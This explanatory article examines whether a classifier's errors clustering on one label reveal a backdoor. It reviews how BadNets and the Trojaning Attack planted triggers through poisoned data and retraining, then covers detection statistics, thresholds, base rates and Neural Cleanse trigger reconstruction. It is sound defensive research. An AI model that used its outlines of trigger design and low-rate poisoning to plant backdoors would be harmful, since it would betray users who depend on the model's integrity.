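# Concentration of a classifier's errors on one label as a sign of a backdoor

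## Classifiers, backdoors and three kinds of error

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of categories, for instance photographs of road signs into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. Most image classifiers are now neural networks, whose behaviour depends on numerical parameters (weights) that training adjusts using a large set of examples. Someone who controls part of the training can plant a backdoor, also called a trojan. The finished network works normally except on inputs that contain a hidden trigger, to which it gives a label the attacker chose.

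In 2018 researchers proposed that a network's errors might reveal a backdoor. If the backdoor pulls inputs towards one label, that label may also receive most of the errors, while the errors of a clean model (one trained without a planted backdoor) may spread over many labels. Whether this holds depends a good deal on which errors one counts.

### From scores to an error distribution

For each input, the network computes one score per class. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one by raising the constant e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. If a photograph gets the scores 2.0 for stop, 1.0 for speed limit and 0.1 for warning, softmax gives roughly 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. People usually treat these numbers as probabilities. The predicted label is the class with the largest number, which is "stop" in this example.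 An error distribution counts only predicted labels, so a wrong label with a softmax value of 0.99 counts the same as one with a value of 0.35.

A tester measures how well the network does by running it on a test set, a collection of examples that have known true labels and were not used in training. Accuracy is the share of these examples that the network labels correctly. To see which wrong labels it gave, the tester needs a confusion matrix. In the matrix below, each row is a true class and each column is a predicted label (some authors swap the two). The numbers are invented and cover 300 photographs, 100 of each sign.

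| True class | Predicted stop | Predicted speed limit | Predicted warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 90 | 8 | 2 |
| Speed limit | 3 | 92 | 5 |
| Warning | 2 | 10 | 88 |
| **Errors that got this label** | **5** | **18** | **7** |

The diagonal holds the 270 correct answers, so the accuracy is 90%. The other 30 answers are errors. Each row covers one true class, and the warning row shows that the network mislabels twelve of the hundred warning signs. Adding up a column without its diagonal entry gives the number of errors that received that label. Dividing the three totals by 30 gives the error distribution, which is 17% for stop, 60% for speed limit and 23% for warning. In general, if C(i, j) is the number of inputs of true class i that got label j, the share of label j is the sum of C(i, j) over every i other than j, divided by the number of all errors. The largest share, 60% here, is the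 top-label share.

Whether 60% of the errors makes a label dominant depends on the reference distribution, which is the distribution of errors expected from a clean model on the same task. Some signs look more alike than others, so there is no reason to expect a clean model to split its errors evenly, which would give each label 33% with three labels or 10% with ten. A statistical test is needed to decide whether the gap between the observed share and the reference is more than chance. With thirty errors, chance alone can produce a large gap.

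### A backdoor in a road-sign classifier

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, built the example that much of the later work starts from. They used a data set of 8,612 images and a network that finds road signs in pictures from a car-mounted camera and sorts them into the same three classes. They wanted the network to label a stop sign as a speed-limit sign whenever it carried a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note. The yellow square is the trigger, and "speed limit" is the target label. They kept the network's design and changed the training data. They pasted the square, scaled to the size of the sign, onto copies of stop-sign images, labelled those copies "speed limit", and trained the network on them together with the untouched images. They then repeated this with a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower as triggers.

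| Network | Accuracy on clean signs | Triggered stop signs labelled "speed limit" |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 90.0% | not reported |
| Backdoored, yellow square | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| Backdoored, bomb | 87.1% | 94.2% |
| Backdoored, flower | 90.2% | 93.7% |

They also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The backdoored network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

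The right-hand column is an attack success rate. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, define this as the share of triggered inputs that get the target label, counted over every class except the target class itself. The exception matters. A speed-limit sign with a yellow square should get the label "speed limit" anyway, and in a test with ten equally large classes a perfect clean model would score 10% if one left those inputs in. (Gu and colleagues attacked stop signs only, so their figures cover one class.)

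Guo and colleagues define the poisoning rate as the share of examples in the merged training set that are poisoned. An attack can succeed at a low rate. In an experiment by Gu and colleagues on handwritten digits, the attack worked when triggered images made up 10% of the training data. The survey by Guo and colleagues describes an attack on a face-recognition system that succeeded more than 90% of the time at a rate of about 0.01%. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on defences and found that rates of 1% and 5% were the most common.

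A backdoored network stays accurate on clean inputs (inputs that carry no trigger) partly because the attacker needs it to. In the setting of Gu and colleagues, the customer tests the network on a private set of clean images and rejects it if its accuracy falls below an agreed figure. Training makes this requirement easy to meet. Guo and colleagues write the quantity that training minimises as a sum of two terms, one for the clean examples and one for the poisoned ones. The clean examples are usually the large majority and keep pushing the weights towards correct answers. The poisoned examples push towards a different answer only where the trigger is present, so the two terms seldom conflict. Gu and colleagues found a sign of this in their road-sign networks, where three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer (the last of the layers that extract visual features) became active only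 when the trigger was in the picture.

This explanation poses a problem for the 2018 idea. If the backdoor is inactive on every clean input, the model's errors on those inputs should look like any other model's and won't reveal the target label. The idea can work only if the backdoor slightly affects the network's behaviour even when the trigger is absent.

There are signs that a backdoor changes how a classifier behaves on clean inputs. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, *BackdoorBench* (2024) reports 93.65% accuracy for one common network after normal training. *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes* (2024) reports 91.32% for the same type of network with a BadNets backdoor at a poisoning rate of 10%, and 84.48% with a backdoor whose trigger is a sinusoidal signal. The comparison is rough because the figures come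 from different papers, but the nine-point gap for the sinusoidal trigger is large, though a buyer would notice it only if he knew what accuracy to expect.

However, a backdoored classifier's extra errors need not go to the target label. In the road-sign experiment, accuracy on genuine speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% in the clean network to 82.9% with the yellow square trigger, 84.7% with the flower and 76.3% with the bomb. None of those extra errors can have gone to the target label, because it is the correct label for a speed-limit sign. These results come from three networks on one small task, so they do not establish how backdoors affect errors in general.

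### Ordinary, triggered and provoked errors

Papers on backdoors use the word "misclassification" for at least three situations, and the same claim about it can be trivially true in one and doubtful in another.

Ordinary errors are the mistakes a network makes on clean, undisturbed test inputs. All thirty errors in the matrix above are ordinary. Good classifiers make few of them. *BackdoorBench* gives an accuracy of 93.65% on CIFAR-10, which means that the network mislabels 635 of the 10,000 test images. The clean digit classifier of Gu and colleagues had an error rate of about 0.5%. Published results also tend to describe ordinary errors by row rather than by column. For example, Gu and colleagues list the error rate for each digit, and nines have the highest rate in both the clean network (1.19%) and the backdoored one (0.99%). The list does not show which digits the networks mistook those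 nines for, which is the information needed for an error distribution.

The attacker wants the model to make errors on triggered inputs. In an attack with one target label, these errors concentrate on that label by design, and the attack success rate measures the share of triggered inputs that receive it. Their concentration is therefore uninteresting as a means of detection. Counting them together with ordinary errors can make a weak pattern look overwhelming. Suppose a researcher adds 100 stop signs with yellow squares to the invented test set above, and the network labels 90 of them "speed limit" and the rest correctly. There are now 120 errors, 108 of them labeled "speed limit", so the top-label share has risen from 60% to 90% even though the ordinary errors have not changed.

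The term "error" can also be confusing. In their digit experiments, Gu and colleagues compute the error on triggered images against the attacker's labels, so their figure of at most 0.09% means that the attack almost always succeeded. Nearly all of the same images would count as errors if they were compared with the true digits.

Provoked errors occur when a tester who doesn't know the trigger deliberately disturbs the images or the network. The tester may add random noise to clean images, or compute an adversarial perturbation, a change too slight for a person to notice that makes the network mislabel an image it had classified correctly. The tester may instead alter the network's weights or the activity of its neurons. Clean models also make errors under these disturbances. Gu and colleagues describe adversarial inputs as bugs in non-malicious models, in contrast to backdoors, which someone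 inserts deliberately. Provoked errors are therefore not in themselves a sign of a backdoor, but their concentration on one label could be. The fair comparison is with clean models disturbed in the same way.

Provoked errors are useful because a tester can produce as many as needed. However, the result depends on the disturbance as well as on the network, so a label that dominates under one kind of noise may not dominate under another.

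### What the defender has to work with

Guo and colleagues distinguish between a clean test set, which the model's user holds, and a test set with triggers, which the attacker holds. A researcher who writes a paper on backdoors has both and can report results from either. A defender normally has no triggered inputs, so they cannot compute an attack success rate or examine triggered errors, and can look only at ordinary and provoked errors.

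This is the usual position. TrojAI, a backdoor-detection programme that the US intelligence community's research agency launched in 2019, focused from the start on inspecting models after training. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) explain in the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, that organisations take models from vendors and open repositories, often with little or no view of the data and process behind them. They add that trojans stay inactive during normal testing. Nearly 60% of the defences that Abad and colleagues surveyed also operate after training.

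Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025), in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, describe the common form of the detection task. The defender has a trained classifier but not its training set, and can collect a small clean data set with samples from all classes. The defender must decide whether the classifier is backdoored and, if so, identify the target label. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) states that even a defender with full access to a model's weights has neither the trigger nor any backdoored samples.

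*Beyond Small Patches* (2026) distinguishes white-box defenders, who can see the network's parameters, from black-box defenders, who can only submit inputs and observe outputs, with gray-box cases in between. A defender with black-box access and labelled images can observe the network's ordinary errors, but disturbing its weights or neurons requires access to its internals.

The number of labelled images can be the tighter limit. *Prompting the Unseen* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) allows the defender clean samples equal to 1%, 5% or 10% of the test set. For CIFAR-10, the smallest of these is 100 images, on which a network with 93.65% accuracy would make about six errors. Six errors are too few to tell much about how the network's errors are distributed over ten labels, which is a practical reason to provoke more.

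The defender has a finished model and some clean labelled data, but not the trigger or any record of the training. He counts the errors by label and finds that one label dominates. Does that show that the model is backdoored?

A model without a backdoor may still concentrate its errors on one label. Reese and colleagues report that models often develop "natural" trojans, weaknesses that come from shortcuts in ordinary training data, and Yang and colleagues warn that a class with unusually strong features can set off a detector when there is no backdoor. Conversely, a backdoored model may have no dominant label. In one of their digit attacks, Gu and colleagues trained the network to label each triggered digit as the next digit up, so the errors had no single target label.

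## The 2018 proposal and the figure behind it

The suggestion that a backdoor might show in a model's mistakes comes from one paragraph near the end of *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2018), a paper about planting backdoors. The paper describes attacks on networks for face recognition, speech recognition, age estimation, sentence sentiment and simulated driving. It then proposes one defence and supports it with a single chart of the face-recognition network's errors.

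### The attack on the face network

The face network was VGG-Face, a published model that assigns a photograph to one of 2,622 people. Liu and colleagues assumed that the attacker has the finished network but none of its training images, so he cannot poison the training set as Gu and colleagues did with road signs. To make the trigger, they chose a neuron in a middle layer and adjusted the pixels inside a small shape, such as a company logo, until the shape drove that neuron to a very high value. For each of the 2,622 people, they generated an artificial image that the network assigned to that person with high confidence. They then retrained the later layers on two copies of each image, one plain and labelled as that person, the other carrying the trigger and the target label.

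The retraining strengthened the connection between the chosen neuron and the target label's output, and weakened other connections to that output. Liu and colleagues say the weakening compensates for the stronger connection, which would otherwise make the classifier more likely to assign the target label to ordinary photographs of other people as well.

The attack lowered accuracy only slightly on photographs without the trigger, from 78.0% to 75.4%, and the model gave the target label to 95.5% of photographs with the trigger. The photographs came from VGG-Face's own training data, which Liu and colleagues used to check the result but not to carry out the attack.

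### Two observations and one test

Liu and colleagues base the defence on two observations. The attack steers predictions towards one output, so the model should be more likely to give that output in general. The backdoored model also makes wrong decisions when an input contains the trigger. They conclude that a defender could check the distribution of a model's wrong predictions, because in a backdoored model "one of the outputs will take the majority".

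These observations support different tests. If the model is biased towards the target label in general, defenders can test for that bias with clean photographs. They usually can't use errors on triggered inputs because they don't have the trigger. If they did, they could check whether adding it to the same images changed the label, and they wouldn't need an error distribution.

A classifier's general lean toward one label is easier to see in its errors than in all its predictions. Suppose a classifier with ten equally common labels mislabels 500 of 10,000 clean images, and 250 of those 500 get the target label, a top-label share of 50%. The classifier also labels about 950 of the target class's own 1,000 images correctly, so the target label gets about 1,200 of the 10,000 predictions. That is 12%, compared with 10% for an even spread, and a small imbalance in the test set could produce the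 same figure.

However, a general lean is hard to reconcile with the retraining, which weakens connections to the target label to keep clean photographs from receiving it. If the weakening falls short, the target label will collect extra errors. If it goes too far, the target label may collect fewer errors than before, and the network may start giving the target person's photographs other names. Liu and colleagues do not report which happened, but they say that most of the lost accuracy came from borderline cases, presumably photographs that the clean network had only just labelled correctly. Such a photograph could switch to the target label, but it could equally switch to whichever lookalike the clean network had ranked second.

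### What the chart shows

To test their idea, Liu and colleagues collected all the wrong predictions of the clean and the backdoored face network and plotted how each network's errors were distributed across the labels. They describe the clean network's distribution as almost uniform. In the backdoored network's distribution, the target label, number 14, stands out. They report similar patterns in their other backdoored models and conclude that the approach "can potentially detect such attacks".

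The chart is good evidence against an extreme concentration of errors on one label in the clean network, but not against a moderate one, because it groups the 2,622 labels into twelve ranges of about 220 (1–220, 221–440 and so on) and gives only label 14 its own entry. If the errors were spread evenly, each label would get about 0.04% of them and each full range about 8.4%. If one label instead received 1% of all errors, 26 times its even share, its range would rise only to about 9.3%, and the chart would still look almost uniform. A label with 30% of the errors would push its range to about 36%, which would be obvious.

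Liu and colleagues give no error counts for either network, no threshold above which a defender should suspect a backdoor, and no false-positive rate, which is the share of clean models that the check would wrongly flag. Their one clean network would not have been enough to estimate that rate.

At 75.4% accuracy, the face network mislabels 246 of every thousand photographs. This high error rate helps a tester, because the number of errors limits what any test of their distribution can detect. Even so, a tester would need more than 10,000 photographs to average one error per label, which may be why the chart uses ranges.

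The remark about other models is weaker evidence than it seems. The driving network outputs a steering angle between −1 and 1, so it has no labels for errors to concentrate on. The sentiment network has only two labels, positive and negative, so one of them must receive at least half of the errors whether or not the network has a backdoor. The speech and age networks could provide support, but Liu and colleagues report no error distributions for them.

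### Whether the chart counts triggered faces

It is unclear whether the wrong predictions came only from clean photographs or also from photographs with the trigger. An earlier version of the paper, which Liu and colleagues (2017) issued as a technical report, has the same paragraph and chart, so it doesn't resolve this. The chart's caption doesn't clarify this either, because it repeats the caption of the preceding figure, which shows a simulated car leaving the road. Liu and colleagues' conference slides omit the defence.

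The published accuracies allow a rough check. If the chart counts only clean photographs, the target label's extra errors could be new ones caused by the attack or ones that used to go to other labels. The table shows how many new errors the attack caused in five of the backdoored models. Its last column divides the drop in accuracy by the backdoored model's error rate.

| Backdoored model | Accuracy on clean inputs | Drop from clean model (points) | Attack success rate | Additional errors as share of all errors |
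|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face, logo-shaped trigger | 75.4% | 2.6 | 95.5% | 11% |
| Face, trigger covering 4% of the image | 55.2% | 22.8 | 71.5% | 51% |
| Face, trigger covering 10% of the image | 78.0% | 0.0 | 100% | 0% |
| Speech | 96% | 3 | 100% | 75% |
| Age | 55.6% | 0.2 | 100% | 0.5% |

In the face network with the logo-shaped trigger, label 14 would have about 11% of the errors if every additional error went to it. That share would certainly stand out among 2,622 labels, but it is far short of a majority. To reach a majority, label 14 would also have to take over about 44% of the mistakes that the clean network was already making. This is possible, because a slight bias toward label 14 could change the result for photographs whose scores were already close, but it would be a large change for a backdoor designed to have little effect on ordinary inputs.

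The results in the other rows depend heavily on the model. With the trigger that covers 4% of the image, the additional errors alone could give the target label a majority, though the attack lowers accuracy so much that a buyer might well notice. With the trigger that covers 10%, accuracy does not drop. Liu and colleagues do not identify which face model the chart shows. The speech network best supports the view that clean inputs are enough, since its error rate rose from 1% to 4% and the additional errors could make up three quarters of the total. Liu and colleagues do not report which labels the network gave in those errors.

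Including triggered inputs would produce a dominant label much more easily. In the invented road-sign example, adding them raised the top label's share of errors from 60% to 90%. They can also create a dominant label when the clean errors show no sign of one. If the ten-label classifier gives 50 of its 500 clean errors to each label, the target label has 10% of the errors, which is an even share. If the test set also includes 100 triggered images from the other classes, and 99 of them get the target label while one gets its correct label, the target label has 149 of 599 errors, or 25%. The triggered images make up only about 1% of the test set, but they account for the whole increase.

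A clean model would show no such rise on the same 100 images if it labelled most of them correctly. Liu and colleagues found that a trigger has little effect on a network without the matching backdoor. When they retrained a clean age network to recognise gender, the trigger lowered its accuracy only from 76.7% to 74.8%. On a mixed test set, a clean model would therefore produce a flat distribution and a backdoored model would produce one with a spike, even if the two behaved identically on every clean input.

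The same arithmetic fits the claim about a majority rather well. Suppose Liu and colleagues ran every photograph through the face network twice, once clean and once with the logo-shaped trigger. Every hundred photographs would produce about 25 ordinary errors and about 95 triggered photographs with label 14. Label 14 would then account for between 77% and 80% of all errors, depending on whether the network labelled the remaining triggered photographs correctly.

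Liu and colleagues also tested the attack on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a public collection of photographs that has no people in common with VGG-Face's training data, so any name the network gives to one of these faces is wrong. They note that the clean network assigns unfamiliar faces to arbitrary people with very low confidence, while the backdoored network gave the target label to every unfamiliar face that carried the trigger. If the chart includes these photographs, one would expect something close to a uniform distribution for the clean network and a large spike for the backdoored one.

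None of this proves that the chart includes triggered faces. A defence is meant for someone who lacks the trigger, which is a reason to read "wrongly predicted results" as mistakes on clean photographs. But the paragraph mentions wrong decisions on triggered inputs immediately before it proposes the check, and a majority of errors is much more likely to fall on one label if those inputs are counted. If they are, the chart mostly shows that the attack works, which the 95.5% attack success rate had already established. Using the chart as evidence about ordinary errors means assuming that it excludes triggered faces. Only measurements on clean inputs can show whether ordinary errors concentrate on one label.

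### Other early detectors

*Neural Cleanse* (2019) looks for backdoors in a different way, by reconstructing possible triggers from a finished network. It describes its method as "the first robust and generalizable detection and mitigation system" for backdoors, which suggests that the proposal Liu and colleagues made a year earlier was not a working detector.

Blancas Reyes and Speyer, in *Neural Trojans*, cite the 2017 technical report but do not test its check on ordinary errors. One of their detectors is similar, though, because it counts the labels of provoked errors. It starts with one correctly labelled image of each handwritten digit and computes which pixels have an unusually strong influence on the network's scores. Over many trials, it fills those pixels with random values and collects the predictions that change. The detector's score is the share of changed predictions that got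 the most common label, and they treat a score above 0.5 as a sign of a backdoor.

They ran each of six attacks ten times. The detector flagged none of the clean networks. It caught every network whose trigger was a set of scattered pixels, a square that moved about the image, or a reduction in the number of grey levels. It caught half of those with a square in a fixed place and half of those with a trigger that hollowed out solid strokes. It caught none of those whose trigger shifted the whole digit by up to three pixels, although that attack succeeded 90% of the time.

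## How to measure concentration and set a threshold

Liu and colleagues, and Blancas Reyes and Speyer, both looked for a label with more than half of the errors. That cut-off ignores the number of labels, so it is meaningless for two labels and far too strict for 2,622, where a label with only 5% of the errors would have 131 times as many as if the errors were spread evenly. A better test needs a statistic for the concentration, a reference distribution, and a threshold that allows for chance.

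### Five statistics

Let n be the number of errors, K the number of labels, q(j) the share of errors assigned label j, and r(j) the share the reference distribution predicts for that label.

The top-label share, max q(j), is easy to read and identifies a suspected target label, but it can miss a label whose share has risen sharply from a low base. Suppose 20% of clean models' errors go to label A and 2% go to label B. A backdoor could raise B's share to 15%, a large increase, and A would still have the largest share. Comparing each q(j) with its r(j) avoids this problem.

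Entropy describes the whole distribution with one number:

H = −Σ q(j) log₂ q(j)

The sum runs over all labels, and a label with no errors adds nothing. With ten labels, H is 3.32 bits if the errors spread evenly and 0 if one label gets them all. But entropy can be low without a single dominant label. If one label has 28% of the errors and the other nine have 8% each, H is 3.14 bits. H is almost the same, 3.13 bits, if five labels have 15% each and five have 5% each, although no single label stands out. Entropy is also low when there are few errors. Sixty errors can give at most 5.9 bits, whereas an even spread over 2,622 labels would give 11.4.

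The chi-squared statistic compares counts with a reference:

X² = Σ (O(j) − E(j))² / E(j)

O(j) is the number of errors that got label j, and E(j) = n·r(j) is the number the reference predicts. With ten labels and a correct reference, X² exceeds 16.9 in about 5% of clean models. The statistic allows for sample size, but it is less sensitive to a single dominant label because it tests all labels at once. With 500 errors and an even reference, each label should get 50. If one label gets 69 and the others share the rest equally, X² is only 8.0. That label would need 78 errors to push X² past 16.9. Because the differences are squared, a label with too few errors also raises X². The 16.9 threshold is unreliable when the expected counts fall below about five, as they would in a face network with thousands of labels and a few hundred errors.

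Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each distribution with their average, m(j) = (q(j) + r(j))/2:

JS = ½ Σ q(j) log₂(q(j)/m(j)) + ½ Σ r(j) log₂(r(j)/m(j))

Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no label in common. In *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) apply it to all of a model's predictions rather than its errors. They chose it because it is symmetric and stays finite when some classes have a probability near zero. Like chi-squared, it does not distinguish too many errors on a label from too few, but it does not adjust for sample size as chi-squared does. With ten labels and an even reference, the average divergence from chance alone is about 0.003 bits at 500 errors and about 0.03 bits at 60. The distribution with one label at 28% has a divergence of 0.039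 bits, so a threshold low enough to flag it would also flag many clean models with 60 errors.

The fifth statistic is the outlier index that *Neural Cleanse* made common. It uses the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of a set of values from their own median. For one value x(j) per label,

index(j) = |x(j) − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

The constant makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation when the values follow a normal distribution. One extreme value barely changes a median, so a target label's own value does not inflate the spread enough to hide it. *Neural Cleanse* computes the index from the sizes of reconstructed triggers and flags a label if its trigger is unusually small and its index exceeds 2. *AEVA* (2021) applies the index to a different score for each label. A tester could also apply it to error counts and look for unusually large ones.

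Suppose ten labels get 38, 41, 44, 46, 47, 49, 51, 53, 56 and 75 errors. The median is 48, and the median distance from it is 4.5. The label with 75 errors has an index of 27/(1.4826 × 4.5), or about 4.0, and no other label has an index above 1.5.

The index compares labels only with other labels in the same model, so a label that attracts errors in every clean model looks like an outlier. The index fails when more than half of the labels have no errors, because the median and the MAD are then both zero. It also works less well when there are many target labels. *Neural Cleanse* found that detection in a traffic-sign network with 43 labels became very difficult once more than eight labels had their own backdoors.

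### Why 2 is a poor universal cut-off

If the values for a clean model were independent and normally distributed, each label would have a 2.3% chance of passing the threshold of 2 on the suspicious side. With ten labels, the chance that at least one passes is 21%. In a backdoored face network with 1,283 labels, *Neural Cleanse* flagged the target label and 23 others, while a normal distribution would give about 29 by chance. But no label in the clean version of that network passed 2, so the normal distribution is an unreliable guide.

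*Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts* (2021) reports that a threshold of 2 sometimes leads to very high false-positive rates, and calls the choice of threshold somewhat arbitrary. It instead uses the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. The AUC is sensible for comparing detectors, but a defender with one model still has to choose a threshold. *PolicyCleanse* (2022), which looks for backdoors in reinforcement-learning agents, uses a threshold of 4.

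Xiang, Xiong and Li (2023), in *UMD*, let the cut-off rise with the number of comparisons, N:

cut-off = Φ⁻¹((1 − β)^(1/N))

Here β is the accepted probability of a false alarm for the whole model, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With β at 5%, the cut-off is 2.57 for ten comparisons, 3.04 for 43 and 4.11 for 2,622. They also exclude the suspects from the MAD calculation so that a real backdoor does not distort it. Their detector wrongly flagged one of ten clean CIFAR-10 networks, while *Neural Cleanse*, which they set to a 5% false-alarm rate, flagged four.

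*No Trust Issues Here* (2025), a report on winning entries in a detection contest, replaces the index with a fitted distribution. Its method finds the highest confidence the model reaches for each class, sets the largest value aside and fits an exponential distribution to the others. It flags the model if that distribution gives the value set aside a probability below 0.08. This threshold is a tuned setting rather than a false-alarm rate. A clean ten-class model would be flagged more than half the time if its values were independent draws from an exponential distribution.

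### How many errors a label needs to stand out

For error counts, a tester can calculate the threshold directly. Suppose there are ten labels and each of a clean model's errors has a 10% chance of falling on any given label, independently of the other errors. The number of errors on a given label, out of n in total, then follows a binomial distribution. The probability of k or more is the sum of C(n, i) × 0.1^i × 0.9^(n−i) for i from k to n, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i errors out of n.

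The tester will examine all ten labels and wants at most a 5% chance of flagging a clean model. Using the Bonferroni correction, the tester divides the 5% by ten, which allows each label a 0.5% chance of a false alarm.

With 500 errors, the probability that a given label gets 68 or more of them is 0.61%, which is too high. The probability of 69 or more is 0.41%, so the threshold is 69. A network with 99.4% accuracy on 10,000 images makes only 60 errors. The probability that a given label gets 13 or more of them is 0.57%, and the probability of 14 or more is 0.20%, so the threshold is 14.

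| Errors | Expected per label | Needed to stand out | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.6 | 4 | 67% |
| 60 | 6 | 14 | 23% |
| 500 | 50 | 69 | 14% |
| 5,000 | 500 | 556 | 11% |

These thresholds limit false alarms but do not guarantee detection. If a backdoor raises a label's underlying share to 14%, a sample of 500 errors will include at least 69 with that label only a little more than half the time. For a 95% chance of detection, the underlying share must be about 17% with 500 errors and about a third with 60. Because an accurate network makes few ordinary errors, it can lean considerably toward its target label and a test of those errors will still probably miss it.

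### The choice of reference

The calculation above uses a uniform reference, which gives each label a share of 1/K. This requires no knowledge of the task, but it assumes that a clean model is equally likely to choose any wrong label. Even then, 1/K is only approximate, because an error never assigns an input to its own class. If inputs of class j produce a share e(j) of the errors, label j should receive a share of (1 − e(j))/(K − 1). With ten labels, a class whose inputs produce 30% of the errors should receive 7.8% of all errors rather than 10%.

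A second option is to use training-class frequencies as the reference. A network trained on many more speed-limit signs than warning signs may predict "speed limit" more often for images it classifies with low confidence. Wang and colleagues use these frequencies and note that the TrojAI programme supplies such statistics with its models. But the frequencies don't show which classes look alike, and on a balanced data set such as CIFAR-10 they are the same as the uniform reference.

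The best reference is the errors of clean models trained for the same task, because they reflect both class frequencies and natural confusions between classes. This reference is also the hardest to obtain.

The invented road-sign classifier made 30 errors, and in 18 of them it predicted "speed limit". The table below shows the results of testing that count against each reference, with a correction for three labels. The 40% and 50% figures are also invented.

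| Reference | Expected share for "speed limit" | Chance of 18 or more | Corrected for three labels | Flagged at 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 33% | 0.25% | 0.7% | Yes |
| Training-class frequencies | 40% | 2.1% | 6.4% | No |
| Errors of clean models | 50% | 18% | 54% | No |

The same 18 errors are strong evidence of concentration when compared with a uniform reference, but no evidence when compared with the clean models. The opposite can also happen. If a label receives 2% of the clean models' errors and 10% of the suspect model's, the suspect model can look normal compared with a uniform reference. But if it made 500 errors, 50 of them fell on that label, and the clean models' rate predicts only 10. That difference is far beyond chance.

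Collecting more errors does not correct a wrong reference and can produce more false positives. Suppose clean models give one label 14% of their errors. With 500 errors per model, the uniform test flags more than half of these models. With 5,000, the threshold drops to about 11% and the test flags nearly all of them.

### Calibrating on clean models

Clean models also differ from one another, because training starts from random weights and presents the examples in random order. A binomial threshold around their average doesn't account for this variation, so it will flag too many clean models. A simpler method is to compute the chosen statistic for several clean models and use the highest value as the threshold. If the tester has m clean models, a new clean model from the same training process has a 1 in m + 1 chance of exceeding the threshold. The false-alarm rate is therefore 50% with one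 clean model, 5% with 19, and 1% with 99.

The clean models used to set the threshold should come from the same training process as the model being tested, because differences in training can cause false alarms. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) measures how fine-tuning changes a language model's weights and sets its threshold at the highest score among a group of clean models. Two clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate scored 5% and 6% above that threshold. Rescaling each model's weight changes to the typical size for clean models removed both false alarms.

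Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026) also had to set a threshold, though in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* they score the weights of a network's last layer rather than its errors. They report that a single threshold gives a high false-positive rate because the scale of the scores varies with the attack, the architecture and the data set. Their detector, DFBScanner, instead compares a model's scores across all classes with the average scores of clean models and flags the model if the difference is too large. They used 160 clean and 864 backdoored models to configure it. The best version caught 97% of 1,200 backdoored models and flagged 2 of 210 clean ones, though in a larger test it flagged 16 of 382 clean models.

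A defender will seldom have such a collection. Xiang and colleagues assume that the defender has no clean classifier, since anyone who had one could use it for the task. This reasoning applies strongly to a single buyer, but less to a platform or public authority that inspects many models. Such an inspector may also be able to compare the models with one another. Yu and colleagues mixed 18 backdoored CIFAR-10 models with 126 clean ones and looked for outliers without a separate reference set. They caught 17 of the backdoored models and flagged no clean ones. This approach depends on most of the pool being clean.

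### What a flag says about the model

*Neural Cleanse* says a model with an index above 3 has a more than 99.7% probability of being backdoored. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) similarly calls any model with an index above 2 "more than 95% likely" to be backdoored. Both papers mistake the share of ordinary values that fall below the threshold for the probability that a flagged model is backdoored. Under a normal distribution, about 95% of ordinary values lie within 2 of the median, but the probability of a backdoor also depends on how common backdoored models are.

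Suppose 10 of 1,000 models have a backdoor, and a test catches 95% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. On average, it will flag 9.5 of the 10 backdoored models and 49.5 of the 990 clean ones, so only 16% of the 59 flagged models are backdoored. The flag is still informative, because it raises the probability of a backdoor from 1% to 16%. Among the 941 models that pass, the probability falls to about 0.05%.

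Benchmarks often contain more backdoored models than clean ones, which can make a flag look more reliable than it would be where backdoors are rare. The smaller test by Yu and colleagues had almost six times as many backdoored models as clean ones. If only 1% of models were backdoored, a flag would be correct about half the time at that test's detection and false-alarm rates, and about 19% of the time at the larger test's rates.

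The base rate should also influence the threshold. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026) picks the threshold that maximises Youden's J, the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, over a pool of clean and poisoned models. This gives the two rates equal weight however rare backdoors are. A test with 95% detection and 5% false alarms has a J of 0.90, while a stricter test with 80% detection and 0.5% false alarms has a J of 0.795. In the example above, however, the stricter test would flag about 13 models, eight of them backdoored. An inspector who has to investigate every flag by hand might well prefer it.

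### From a flagged label to a trigger

Even a weak flag can save work, because it suggests where to look for a trigger. *Neural Cleanse* treats each label in turn as the possible target and searches for the smallest change that sends images from all other classes to it. The search adjusts a pattern, Δ, and a mask, m, which sets how strongly the pattern covers each pixel. A clean image x becomes

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ

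The search minimises the network's error in assigning x′ to the chosen label, plus a penalty on the total size of the mask. It adjusts the penalty so that the network still assigns more than 99% of the changed images to that label. If the label is the target of a backdoor, a small mask should be enough.

Repeating this for every label is slow. It took 5.2 hours on the face network with 1,283 labels, or about 14.6 seconds per label, and could take up to 17 days on the 2,622-label face networks of Liu and colleagues. If the errors concentrate on one label, the tester can check that label first, which takes about ten minutes on the larger networks.

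The tester still needs to search some other labels, because a mask is only small relative to the masks for labels without a backdoor. The tester could use a shortcut from *Neural Cleanse*, which runs a brief search for every label, then completes the search only for the 100 most suspicious labels and 100 random ones used to estimate the normal spread. This cut the time for the 1,283-label network to 1.3 hours. If the errors had already singled out one label, searching it and 100 random ones would take about 25 minutes.

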